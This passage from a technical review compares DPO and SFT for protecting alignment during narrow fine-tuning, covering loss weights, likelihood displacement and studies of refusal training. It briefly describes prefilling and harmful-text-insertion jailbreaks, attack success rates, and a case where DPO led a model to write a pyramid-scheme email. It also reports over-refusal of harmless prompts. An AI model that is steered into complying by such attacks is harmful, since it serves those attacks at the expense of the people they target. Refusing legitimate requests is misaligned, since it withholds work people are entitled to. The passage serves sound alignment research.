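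After recovery, the margin is $0.1 \times (5 + 25) = 3$, and the pair's weight has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, so the pair now contributes little to DPO's updates. The SFT gradient has no such weight. The chosen wording is still very unlikely at a log-probability of −15, and SFT keeps raising its probability until the model reproduces it nearly word for word. A developer who trains with SFT for many passes over a few hundred examples therefore risks memorisation.

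Most of the recovery in this example comes from the rejected answer, whose log-probability fell by 25 while that of the chosen answer rose by only 5. The DPO loss would be just as low if the chosen answer had ended at −30 and the rejected one at −58. The chosen answer would then be less likely than at the start, an effect known as likelihood displacement, and its SFT loss would be 30.

These numbers also depend on which model serves as the reference. If a developer repairs a model after narrow fine-tuning and uses the damaged model as the reference, log-probabilities of −24 and −15 give a margin of zero. Returning to the original −20 and −18 would then give a margin of 0.7 and a loss of 0.40. The loss would fall with the repair, but it would contain no information about the original model's log-probabilities.

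### The role of β

$\beta$ weights the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, but in the DPO loss it determines how far a pair's two log-probabilities must separate before the pair loses its influence. The next table varies only $\beta$ for the recovered Sydney pair, in which the chosen answer's log-probability has gained 30 on the rejected one's.

| $\beta$ | Margin | DPO loss | Share of starting weight left |
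|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.05 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 15 | Almost 0 | Almost 0% |

With $\beta = 0.5$, this pair would have almost stopped affecting training long before the gap reached 30. With $\beta = 0.01$, its effect would have barely begun to shrink by then. All three values are used in practice. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, while Wang, Cheng and colleagues used 0.01. A larger $\beta$ seems more cautious for a developer who wants to preserve a model, since training then does less to push apart answers that the model already orders correctly.

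A smaller $\beta$ also makes every DPO gradient smaller. This matters little when DPO is the only loss, because the usual optimisers rescale gradients by their recent size. It matters more when the same update also includes task data.

Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO trades reward against drift by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. They varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 and compared the results with those of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF. DPO gave the highest reward at every level of KL divergence from the reference model. A classifier supplied both the preferences and the final scores, so the labels were much cleaner than most human ones.

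### What each loss leaves undetermined

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with three possible answers to show how differently the two losses constrain a model. The training data contains only one pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$, so $y_3$ never appears.

| Distribution | $y_1$ (chosen) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (absent) | DPO loss | SFT loss |
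|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.20 |
| One DPO optimum | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.61 |
| SFT optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss reaches zero when the rejected answer's probability does, provided the chosen answer keeps some probability, no matter how much it keeps or where the rest goes. In the second row, the chosen answer is less likely than it was in the reference model, and the absent answer has gained all the probability that the other two lost. In the Sydney case, the DPO loss would be zero whether $y_3$ was a politer correction that mentions Canberra, a refusal to discuss geography, or the claim that the capital is Melbourne.

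The SFT loss here reaches its minimum only when the chosen answer has probability 1. Below that, the other answers can share the remaining probability in any way without changing the loss. With the chosen answer at 0.5, the model might agree with the user about Sydney half the time or never, and the loss would be the same. Only a probability of 1 for the chosen answer rules out agreement, and it would also rule out every other good way of correcting the user.

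*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) contains an earlier and more extreme version of the example. In it, the reference model never gives the third answer, yet a distribution of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. PPO would not produce this distribution, because its explicit KL penalty, which covers every answer the model gives, including those outside the pairs, would be infinite. The DPO loss compares the model with the reference only on the answers in the dataset. In a real network, where the remaining probability goes depends on how the weights connect those answers to others. Neither toy example includes these connections.

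Experiments with real models show that either kind of freedom can hurt results. Yin and colleagues trained six code models on 3,145 pairs, each contrasting a secure program with a vulnerable one. The original models wrote secure code 70–77% of the time. SFT on the secure programs raised this to 84–90%, while DPO on the pairs reached only 72–81%. Yin and colleagues argue that SFT is enough when the chosen answer is already as good as possible, and that DPO after SFT helps when answers could be better than those in the data, as with code that could always be shorter or faster.

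Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite ranking on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, while SFT on the chosen summaries brought no significant improvement over the starting model. The chosen summaries came from a model much like the one in training, so there was little to gain by imitating them. Alignment examples fall between the two cases. A correction about Sydney has one right answer, as secure code does, but many acceptable wordings. If a developer takes the chosen answers from the original model, SFT again trains the model to imitate what it could already write.

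### Adding DPO to training on a narrow task

A developer who wants to preserve alignment during narrow fine-tuning still has to teach the task, which usually comes with target answers and no rejected ones. The natural combination uses cross-entropy for the task data and DPO for the alignment pairs. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, set out this combination alongside two simpler ones, where $T$ is the task data, $A$ the alignment data and $\lambda$ a weight:

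| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Mixed fine-tuning | $\mathcal{L}_{CE}(T \cup A)$ |
| Up-weighted mixed fine-tuning | $\mathcal{L}_{CE}(T) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{CE}(A)$ |
| Task training with DPO | $\mathcal{L}_{CE}(T) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{DPO}(A)$ |

Azarbal and colleagues left the DPO term unweighted, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 1$. Kolář set $\lambda$ to 0.1 so that the DPO term would not outweigh the task loss. At each step, Kolář's procedure draws one batch of task examples and one batch of pairs, computes the two losses, and adds their gradients before updating the weights. The initial model is the reference throughout, so the margin measures all the drift since fine-tuning began.

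Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, write the same objective as $\lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{DPO} + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{CE}$. The two forms differ only in scale, but a weight of 0.75 in this version corresponds to 3 in the version above.

The value of $\lambda$ alone is a poor guide to how much the pairs count. With $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, a pair begins with a weight of $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$, against 1 for a task example. But software often averages cross-entropy over the tokens of an answer, whereas the DPO code in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a widely used training library, sums the log-probabilities. Each token in a 100-token task answer then has a weight of 0.01, only twice that of a token in the alignment pair. Two studies with the same $\lambda$ may therefore give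 their pairs very different influence if they use different values of $\beta$ or average differently.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues give $2 \times 10^{-5}$ as the usual learning rate for SFT and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO, which is forty times lower. A combined run normally uses one learning rate for both losses, and a rate that suits the task may be far too high for DPO alone. The developer therefore has to use $\lambda$ to limit the effect of the DPO term.

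Yin and colleagues combine the losses for another purpose, which is to keep the chosen answer itself probable. The DPO loss alone does not ensure this, so they add an SFT loss on the same pairs. They weight DPO by $\alpha$ and SFT by $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen answer's tokens. If the Canberra answer has seven tokens and a log-probability of −20, $\alpha$ is about 0.06 and the update is almost pure SFT. As the answer becomes more likely, the weight shifts to DPO.

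### Compute and memory

In mixed fine-tuning, an alignment example takes as long to train on as a task example of equal length. The model runs forwards once to compute the loss and backwards once to compute the gradient, and the backward pass takes roughly twice as long. If a forward pass takes one unit of time, the example takes three. A DPO pair has two answers, so it takes six units, plus two for running the reference model forwards on both. The total is eight units, about 2.7 times as long as for the single example.

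DPO took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as SFT in five of Yin and colleagues' six coding tasks, and almost five times as long in the sixth. For code correctness, one of the five, DPO took 219 minutes and SFT took 122. Average GPU memory was 101 GB for DPO and 76 GB for SFT.

When there are few alignment pairs, DPO needs this extra compute for only a small part of the data. With 6,000 task examples and 300 pairs of similar length, one pass takes about 20,400 units of compute with DPO and 18,900 with mixed fine-tuning, a difference of 8%. If training includes a pair with every task example, repeating each pair twenty times, the difference grows to about 83%.

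The reference model need not take up much memory. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO normally keeps two models in memory, compared with four for classic RLHF. With a LoRA adapter, the original weights stay frozen, and the trainer automatically uses them as the reference, according to Mintlify's *PEFT Integration*, another guide to the TRL library. This is convenient when fine-tuning starts from the aligned model, but if the developer has already merged a task adapter into those weights, the automatic reference is the damaged model.

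Another option in the library, described in Mintlify's *DPO Trainer*, computes the reference log-probabilities once before training and then discards the reference model. For 300 pairs, this means storing 600 numbers. It works only for pairs that exist before training, so a procedure like Kolář's, which collects bad answers during training, must keep the reference model to score each new pair.

Computing both losses in each step, or simple mixing, can take more time and GPU resources than running DPO and SFT separately, because the software has to hold the intermediate results for both. Fernando and colleagues compared simple mixing with DPO followed by SFT. On Pythia-1B, a small open model, mixing took over 50% longer and raised GPU use by more than 35%. On Llama-3-8B, it took up to 58% longer but raised GPU use by only 7%. They avoided most of this overhead by choosing one loss at random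 for each step, using DPO with probability $\lambda$ and SFT otherwise. The average update still follows the weighted sum of the two losses. In two of three settings on Llama-3-8B, this alternating version also had a higher win rate than simple mixing. Developers who prefer to use both losses in every update can compute the two gradients one after the other and add them, which saves memory but not time.

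## Why contrast might protect good behaviour better than imitation

DPO needs more compute per alignment example than SFT, so a developer who uses it should have some reason to expect it to protect alignment better. Three features of its loss suggest that it might. DPO lowers the probability of a specific bad answer, gives more weight to pairs the model has begun to get wrong, and largely ignores what the two answers in a pair have in common. All three depend on assumptions about the pairs. Some experiments have examined models' internals to see what changes.

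### Pushing down the unwanted answer

Narrow fine-tuning on bad advice makes a model more likely to give bad advice. SFT on good answers counters this only indirectly, by making the good answers more likely. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) notes that SFT never contrasts wanted with unwanted behaviour. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes SFT as teaching a model what to do, and many preference methods as also teaching it what not to do. If the rejected answers in DPO resemble the bad advice, DPO counters the effect of the narrow fine-tuning directly.

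SFT can even make the bad answer more likely. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. A small training step changes the two log-probabilities roughly in proportion to these quantities:

| Method | Change in chosen answer | Change in rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | $\lVert g_c \rVert^2$ | $\langle g_c, g_r \rangle$ |
| DPO | $\lVert g_c \rVert^2 - \langle g_c, g_r \rangle$ | $\langle g_c, g_r \rangle - \lVert g_r \rVert^2$ |

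The inner product $\langle g_c, g_r \rangle$ measures how much raising the log-probability of one answer also raises that of the other. It tends to be positive when the answers share words or structure, as the two answers about Sydney do. If $\lVert g_c \rVert^2$ is 4, $\lVert g_r \rVert^2$ is 9 and the inner product is 3, SFT raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 4 units and the rejected one's by 3, while DPO raises the chosen answer's by 1 and lowers the rejected one's by 6.

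This advantage shrinks as the inner product grows. If the inner product were 5, DPO would lower the rejected answer by 4 and the chosen answer by 1. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling gradient entanglement and show that it can make both probabilities rise or fall together.

The developer also has to choose the right bad answer to train against. Lowering the probability of "Yes, Sydney is the capital" may do little about other false answers. Betley's insecure-code model still refused to give a napalm recipe, so pairs that contrast refusing with complying might not have countered its malicious everyday advice.

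### A weight that follows the drift

A pair's weight in the DPO update increases as the model drifts towards the rejected answer and shrinks once the chosen answer is well ahead. DPO should therefore, in principle, repair damage where it occurs and otherwise leave the task training alone.

The effect is limited because damage can at most double a pair's weight. The weight also falls slowly when $\beta$ is small, so DPO can keep updating the model for a long time on pairs that it answered well from the beginning.

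SFT also trains each token less as the model becomes more likely to produce it. A model computes its token probabilities from scores called logits. If the first token of a refusal has probability $p$, SFT pushes its logit up with a strength of $1 - p$. DPO pushes that logit up, and the logit of the rejected answer's first token down, with a strength of $\beta\sigma(-m)$, whatever $p$ is. For a request that the model already refuses 99% of the time, the strengths at the start of training are 0.01 for SFT and 0.05 for DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. DPO can therefore interfere more than SFT at the token that decides whether to refuse. Most of SFT's unnecessary training is on the wording that follows.

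Both brakes depend only on the alignment data. After many passes over a few hundred pairs, the model may rank the responses in every pair correctly and still misbehave on other prompts. The DPO term would then have shrunk even though the model still needed correcting.

### Learning the behaviour or the wording

SFT raises the probability of every token in the chosen answer, including those that only set its tone, length and layout. A model can lower its loss considerably by copying these features without becoming more likely to refuse or correct a user on a new prompt.

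DPO subtracts the rejected answer's gradient from the preferred answer's, so features the two answers share tend to cancel. If the preferred answer is "The capital is Canberra" and the rejected one is "The capital is Sydney", the shared opening cancels exactly and the whole update comes from the name of the city. SFT on the preferred answer would also train the model to say "The capital is".

The contrast works only if the two answers match in everything except the behaviour. Otherwise DPO can exaggerate a stylistic difference, as it did with the headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment. Refusals are especially hard to match, because they are usually short and apologetic, while harmful answers are long and start eagerly. DPO can widen the margin on such pairs by making apologies more likely.

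Training on well-matched pairs can still change a model's behaviour too broadly. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that suppressing sycophancy can make models worse at changing their answers for good reasons. This happened with DPO, with SFT on the chosen answers alone, and with steering, which alters a model's activations without training it. Contrast alone therefore did not teach the models to distinguish pressure from evidence.

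In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used SFT or ORPO to train three base models to refuse harmful requests. ORPO is a preference method that has no reference model and includes an SFT term on the chosen answer. The table gives the attack success rate on 2,000 disguised harmful prompts, as judged by a safety classifier, and the over-refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

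| Model | Attack success, SFT | Attack success, ORPO | Over-refusal, SFT | Over-refusal, ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 21.8% | 59.6% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.2% | 3.4% | 36.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% | 18.8% | 62.4% | 32.0% |

The SFT models often refused harmless requests and answered disguised harmful ones, as they would if they had learned to react to alarming words. ORPO did better on both measures. But the training data also differed, so the contrast between answers may not explain the whole gap. The SFT set had 16,000 general and 4,000 safety prompts, while the ORPO set had 11,179 prompts drawn from the safety data.

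### What changes inside the model

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find out how DPO suppresses a behaviour. Lee and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Each neuron in its feed-forward (MLP) layers adds a particular vector to the model's internal state when it activates, and they found some neurons whose vectors promote insults and swearing. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences over toxic ones.

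After DPO, the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the toxic vectors had hardly changed. Small changes spread across earlier layers had shifted the internal state so that the toxic neurons activated less. DPO had bypassed the behaviour without removing it, and toxicity returned to 0.458 when Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven of these neurons by ten. They suspected that the KL penalty behind DPO keeps the changes small and spread out, but they did not train an SFT model for comparison.

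Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later revised part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, then set the toxic neurons in each original model to their activation levels after DPO, leaving everything else unchanged. This reproduced at most 24% of DPO's effect, and only about 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half moved away from toxicity and the others towards it, which left a net reduction.

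Many small shifts can still add up to a simple overall change. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that, in Llama-2-7B, DPO moved the final internal state in nearly the same direction for every prompt, and that subtracting the average shift almost restored the original behaviour. The paper concludes that DPO teaches models how to behave and not what to believe, but it did not test whether SFT changes beliefs any more than DPO does.

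Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) compared the methods in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, mostly on an artificial language. Each prompt combined an operation with some text, and certain combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". They trained small transformers, with about three million parameters, to answer unsafe prompts with a "null" token, which stood for a refusal. They used SFT, DPO, or a form of unlearning that raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one without a reference model. The table shows how accurately the models carried out instructions they should have refused.

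| Test | SFT | DPO | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unsafe prompts | 51.6% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| Unsafe operation combined with a safe one | 88.1% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Text that mixes safe and unsafe content | 100% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| Operation in an unfamiliar form | 100% | 96.1% | 98.5% |

All three methods also scored above 99% for producing null tokens on ordinary unsafe prompts. A model cannot refuse and comply in the same answer, so the first row probably measures what the models do after a compliant beginning. The two methods that use rejected answers suppressed compliance much more than SFT in the first two tests, but none of the three withstood the last two. Jain and colleagues modified DPO to give the rejected answer a coefficient of 0.01 and the chosen one 0.1, so even a small weight on the rejected answer may have helped.

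SFT, DPO and unlearning all made small weight changes that mainly affected unsafe prompts, moving their activations away from those of safe prompts. Successful jailbreaks produced activations similar to those of safe prompts, so the weight changes had little effect on them. DPO and unlearning separated the activations of safe and unsafe prompts more widely than SFT did. But when Jain and colleagues enlarged the SFT weight change, that model also became more resistant to jailbreaks and still performed well on safe prompts. SFT seems to have changed the weights in a useful direction, but by too little. Nguyen and colleagues' results also suggest some similarity between SFT and preference training, since the internal directions for refusal after SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to those of a model trained on written reasoning about safety.

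Jain and colleagues saw similar clusters in Llama models, but safety does not seem to be separate from other abilities in larger models. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues searched five Llama and Qwen models for directions in the weights that affected only safety. The directions that mattered most for safety also mattered for useful skills. Removing them from an update trained on 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples reduced both harmfulness and maths accuracy. A developer therefore probably cannot protect alignment just by preventing task training from changing the weights in certain directions.

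### Why refusals depend on the first few tokens

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues later found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. Even an unaligned model tends to keep refusing once its answer starts with "I cannot", and an aligned model may comply if its answer starts with "Sure, here is". Attackers exploit this by writing the start of the model's answer themselves, a technique called prefilling.

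Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the pattern by the tendency of language models to continue an answer in the way it began. Suppose that after the first $t_c$ tokens of a training answer, the base model gives each correct next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. A nearly certain prediction hardly responds to small changes in the logits, so Lyu and colleagues can bound the gradient of the next-token probabilities:

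$$\lVert \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\leq t}) \rVert < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}, \qquad t > t_c$$

Here $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the weights can affect the logits. If the correct token has probability 0.99, the bound is about $0.14C$, and at 0.9999 it is about $0.014C$. The SFT gradient is a sum over tokens, and the later tokens add little to it, so most of the learning happens at the beginning of the refusal.

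Contrast does not remove this limit. The DPO gradient contains one such sum for the refusal and another for the harmful answer, which also becomes predictable once it has begun. Both sums are small after the first few tokens, so their difference cannot be large. Lyu and colleagues prove that this concentration in the early tokens persists over many training steps if the learning rate is low enough. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes it to the token-by-token loss that SFT, RLHF and DPO share.

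The proof relies on a stronger assumption than the data support. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but Lyu and colleagues consider values around 0.5 already high for ordinary text. At 0.5 the bound is $C$, which hardly restricts the gradient. The analysis is better at explaining why learning favours the first tokens than at showing that the model learns almost nothing from later ones.

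Lyu and colleagues also tested whether a model that has begun to refuse can still be made to comply. They cut a refusal off at a random point, inserted a short piece of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. This attack succeeded more than 75% of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. They then trained the Llama model further on refusals in three ways. The table shows attack success rates with 50 harmful tokens inserted.

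| Where the refusals in training began | Random insertion | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the answer | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| After a harmful opening | 22.3% | 9.0% |
| After harmful text inserted into a refusal | 3.4% | 11.0% |

All three versions used SFT, so the improvement came from showing the model how to recover partway through an answer that began harmfully. Developers could put the same harmful beginnings into DPO pairs, but Lyu and colleagues did not try this.

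Where the decision falls in the output matters more generally. Young (2026) proves in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that when training penalises the harm in a whole answer, tokens that come after the harm is settled receive no gradient. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request, then a decision about whether to answer. The difference between its aligned and unaligned versions was spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision.

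Dishonest or malicious answers can look normal for more than the first few words. For example, a muffin recipe can be sound until it calls for antifreeze. The text before that ingredient does not make it predictable, so the bound on later tokens does not apply there. If the two recipes in a DPO pair were identical up to that ingredient, the training signal would start there, whereas much of the gradient from SFT on the good recipe would come from ordinary ingredients such as flour and sugar.

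## How DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer

The DPO loss can fall while both answers in a pair become less likely and the lost probability goes to other answers, as in the earlier example with three possible answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers over training, even though the loss has fallen.

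Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For the Sydney pair, a shift to another correction that names Canberra is benign, while a shift to an answer that names Melbourne is catastrophic.

### Training on a single word

Razin and colleagues first looked for the effect in the simplest setting they could devise. They showed three models a statement, asked each model whether it would make that statement, and trained it on a one-word answer. After a short round of SFT, they ran DPO for 100 steps, using one prompt and one pair of words per run. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over runs.

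| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, no |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, sure |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.03 did no harm despite its size, because nearly all of the probability went to other spellings of "yes", such as lower-case "yes". The OLMo result is more worrying. The statements in those runs expressed the undesirable view that the ends justify the means, and after five steps of training to prefer "No" to "Never", the model's probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. This reversal was temporary, since most of the probability had moved to lower-case "no" by step 25, but stopping training early would have preserved it.

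Displacement does not require limited model capacity, interactions between many training examples, or the SFT that usually comes before DPO, although earlier papers had blamed these. It appeared in a model with eight billion parameters trained on a single prompt, with or without SFT beforehand.

### Why similar answers cause it

Before predicting a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary also has a vector $W_z$, its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_z, h \rangle$. For one-token answers, the gap that DPO widens is

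$$\log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_r \mid x) = \langle W_c - W_r, h \rangle.$$

Training therefore moves $h$ in the direction $W_c - W_r$, which changes the logit of every other token in proportion to $\langle W_z, W_c - W_r \rangle$. Suppose unembeddings have only two coordinates, the first for negation and the second for how natural the word is as a short reply. The next table shows the effect of moving $h$ by $W_c - W_r$ when "No" is the chosen answer and "Never" is the rejected one.

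| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | +2 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never | (1, −1) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (−1, 2) | +4 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

"No" and "Never" are equally negative, so negation cancels and $W_c - W_r$ is (0, 2). Moving $h$ in that direction favours any natural short reply, and "Yes" gains the most. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but "No" becomes much less likely. The same imbalance can occur in real models. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" was almost perpendicular to the vector for "No", with a component of length 0.16 along that vector and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it.

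Training also changes the unembeddings themselves, which pushes the chosen token up, so displacement happens only when the geometry outweighs this push. Razin and colleagues proved that the chosen token's log-probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this sum is:

$$\langle W_c, W_r \rangle + \sum_{z \neq y_c, y_r} p(z \mid x)\, \langle W_z, W_c - W_r \rangle$$

The first term measures how similar the two answers are, and the second measures how much the difference between them boosts other likely tokens. The proof assumes that training can adjust hidden embeddings freely, but a real network computes them from shared weights.

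### Ranking pairs with the CHES score

A longer answer has a hidden embedding at every position, and these matter too. If the chosen and rejected answers produce similar embeddings, lowering the probability of the rejected tokens also drags down the chosen ones. Razin and colleagues turned this into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

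$H_c$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is $H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$, and a higher score predicts more displacement. For example, if the chosen answer is a refusal with $H_c = (3, 1)$ and the rejected answer is another refusal with $H_r = (4, 1)$, the score is $13 - 10 = 3$. If the rejected answer is instead a compliant one with $H_r = (1, 2)$, the score is $5 - 10 = -5$. The exact theory gives every inner product its own coefficient, but most coefficients were positive in practice, so the score sets them all to one.

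To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, ordering the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on high-scoring groups lowered the log-probability of the chosen answers, while training on low-scoring groups raised it. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so two answers can be worded differently and still be too similar for the model.

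The basic score depends heavily on length because hidden embeddings almost always have positive inner products with one another. A long rejected answer therefore raises the score whatever it contains, so a short refusal paired with a long harmful answer would look riskier than it is. For refusals, Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised score, which divides $H_c$ and $H_r$ by the number of tokens in their respective answers.

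### Training that was meant to strengthen refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two moderately aligned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. They took about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and built the pairs separately for each model:

1. The model wrote two answers to each prompt.
2. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not.
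3. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen answer.
4. If both answers had the same label, a general reward model picked the better one.

Since the models already refused most requests, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. One pass of DPO over the pairs cut Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. For example, Llama had given two almost identical refusals to write an email luring retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote the email after DPO.

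The training data contained nothing meant to make the models more helpful, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop. The learning rate may have made the drop larger. Razin and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the highest rate at which training stayed stable and ten times the usual rate for DPO.

They also tried three remedies. The first added an SFT term on the chosen answers. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The third replaced the pairs with "gold" ones, in which people had labelled one answer as a refusal and the other as compliance.

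| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering worked best on the original data, although it left only about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Low-scoring pairs tended to have one refusal and one compliant answer, so discarding pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers would probably achieve much of the same benefit. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

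With filtered pairs, the models refused more often even though the chosen refusals became far less likely. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals. A developer who monitors only the chosen answers' log-probabilities could therefore mistake a successful run for a failed one. To check, the developer needs to sample new answers and count the refusals.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, had earlier proposed a different explanation, which concerns where probability goes when training pushes an answer down. Consider answers of one token. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of the rejected token $y_r$ changes the logits by

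$$\Delta_z = \eta\, p(z) \quad (z \neq y_r), \qquad \Delta_{y_r} = -\eta\,(1 - p(y_r)).$$

When DPO pushes down a rejected token, the logit of every other token rises in proportion to that token's current probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most probability, and unlikely ones can lose some. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely.

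Suppose narrow fine-tuning has made a model usually give one harmful answer, and the rejected answer in the alignment data is a different harmful answer that the model rarely gives. For simplicity, each answer is one token and $\eta$ is 1.

| Answer | Before | After lowering the rejected answer | After also raising the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual harmful answer | 90% | 95.6% | 78.4% |
| Refusal (chosen) | 9% | 4.3% | 21.3% |
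| Other harmful answer (rejected) | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

On its own, pushing down the rejected answer halves the probability of refusal. But DPO also pushes the refusal up, and in this simple case this more than makes up for the squeeze. Razin and colleagues proved that the chosen token cannot lose probability if the hidden embedding stays fixed, as it does in Ren and Sutherland's analysis. Squeezing therefore cannot fully explain displacement. In longer answers, the two pushes act on tokens that follow different openings and may not cancel out, so squeezing could contribute.

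In Ren and Sutherland's experiments with language models, the probabilities of the chosen answers, the rejected answers and all the similar answers they tracked fell during DPO. The decline was worse after more SFT. This is a reason for caution when using DPO to repair a model after long, narrow fine-tuning, particularly if the rejected answers come from another source and the model would hardly ever give them. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, argues that this reduction is often too small for such easy pairs.

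Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and used DPO to train it to prefer five correct answers over five wrong ones. They deliberately left the model's most likely answer, which was not one of the preferred ones, out of the rejected set. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the rejected ones, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer. A developer should therefore find out which bad answer the model gives most often and include it among the rejected answers.

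### Changing the loss

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the problem to the logarithms in the loss. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Halving the rejected answer's probability to 0.05 widens the margin as much as doubling the chosen answer's to 0.8, but it requires a change of only 0.05 rather than 0.4.

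Adding an SFT term with weight $w$ gives the chosen answer a constant upward push:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{DPO} + w\, \mathcal{L}_{CE}(y_c)$$

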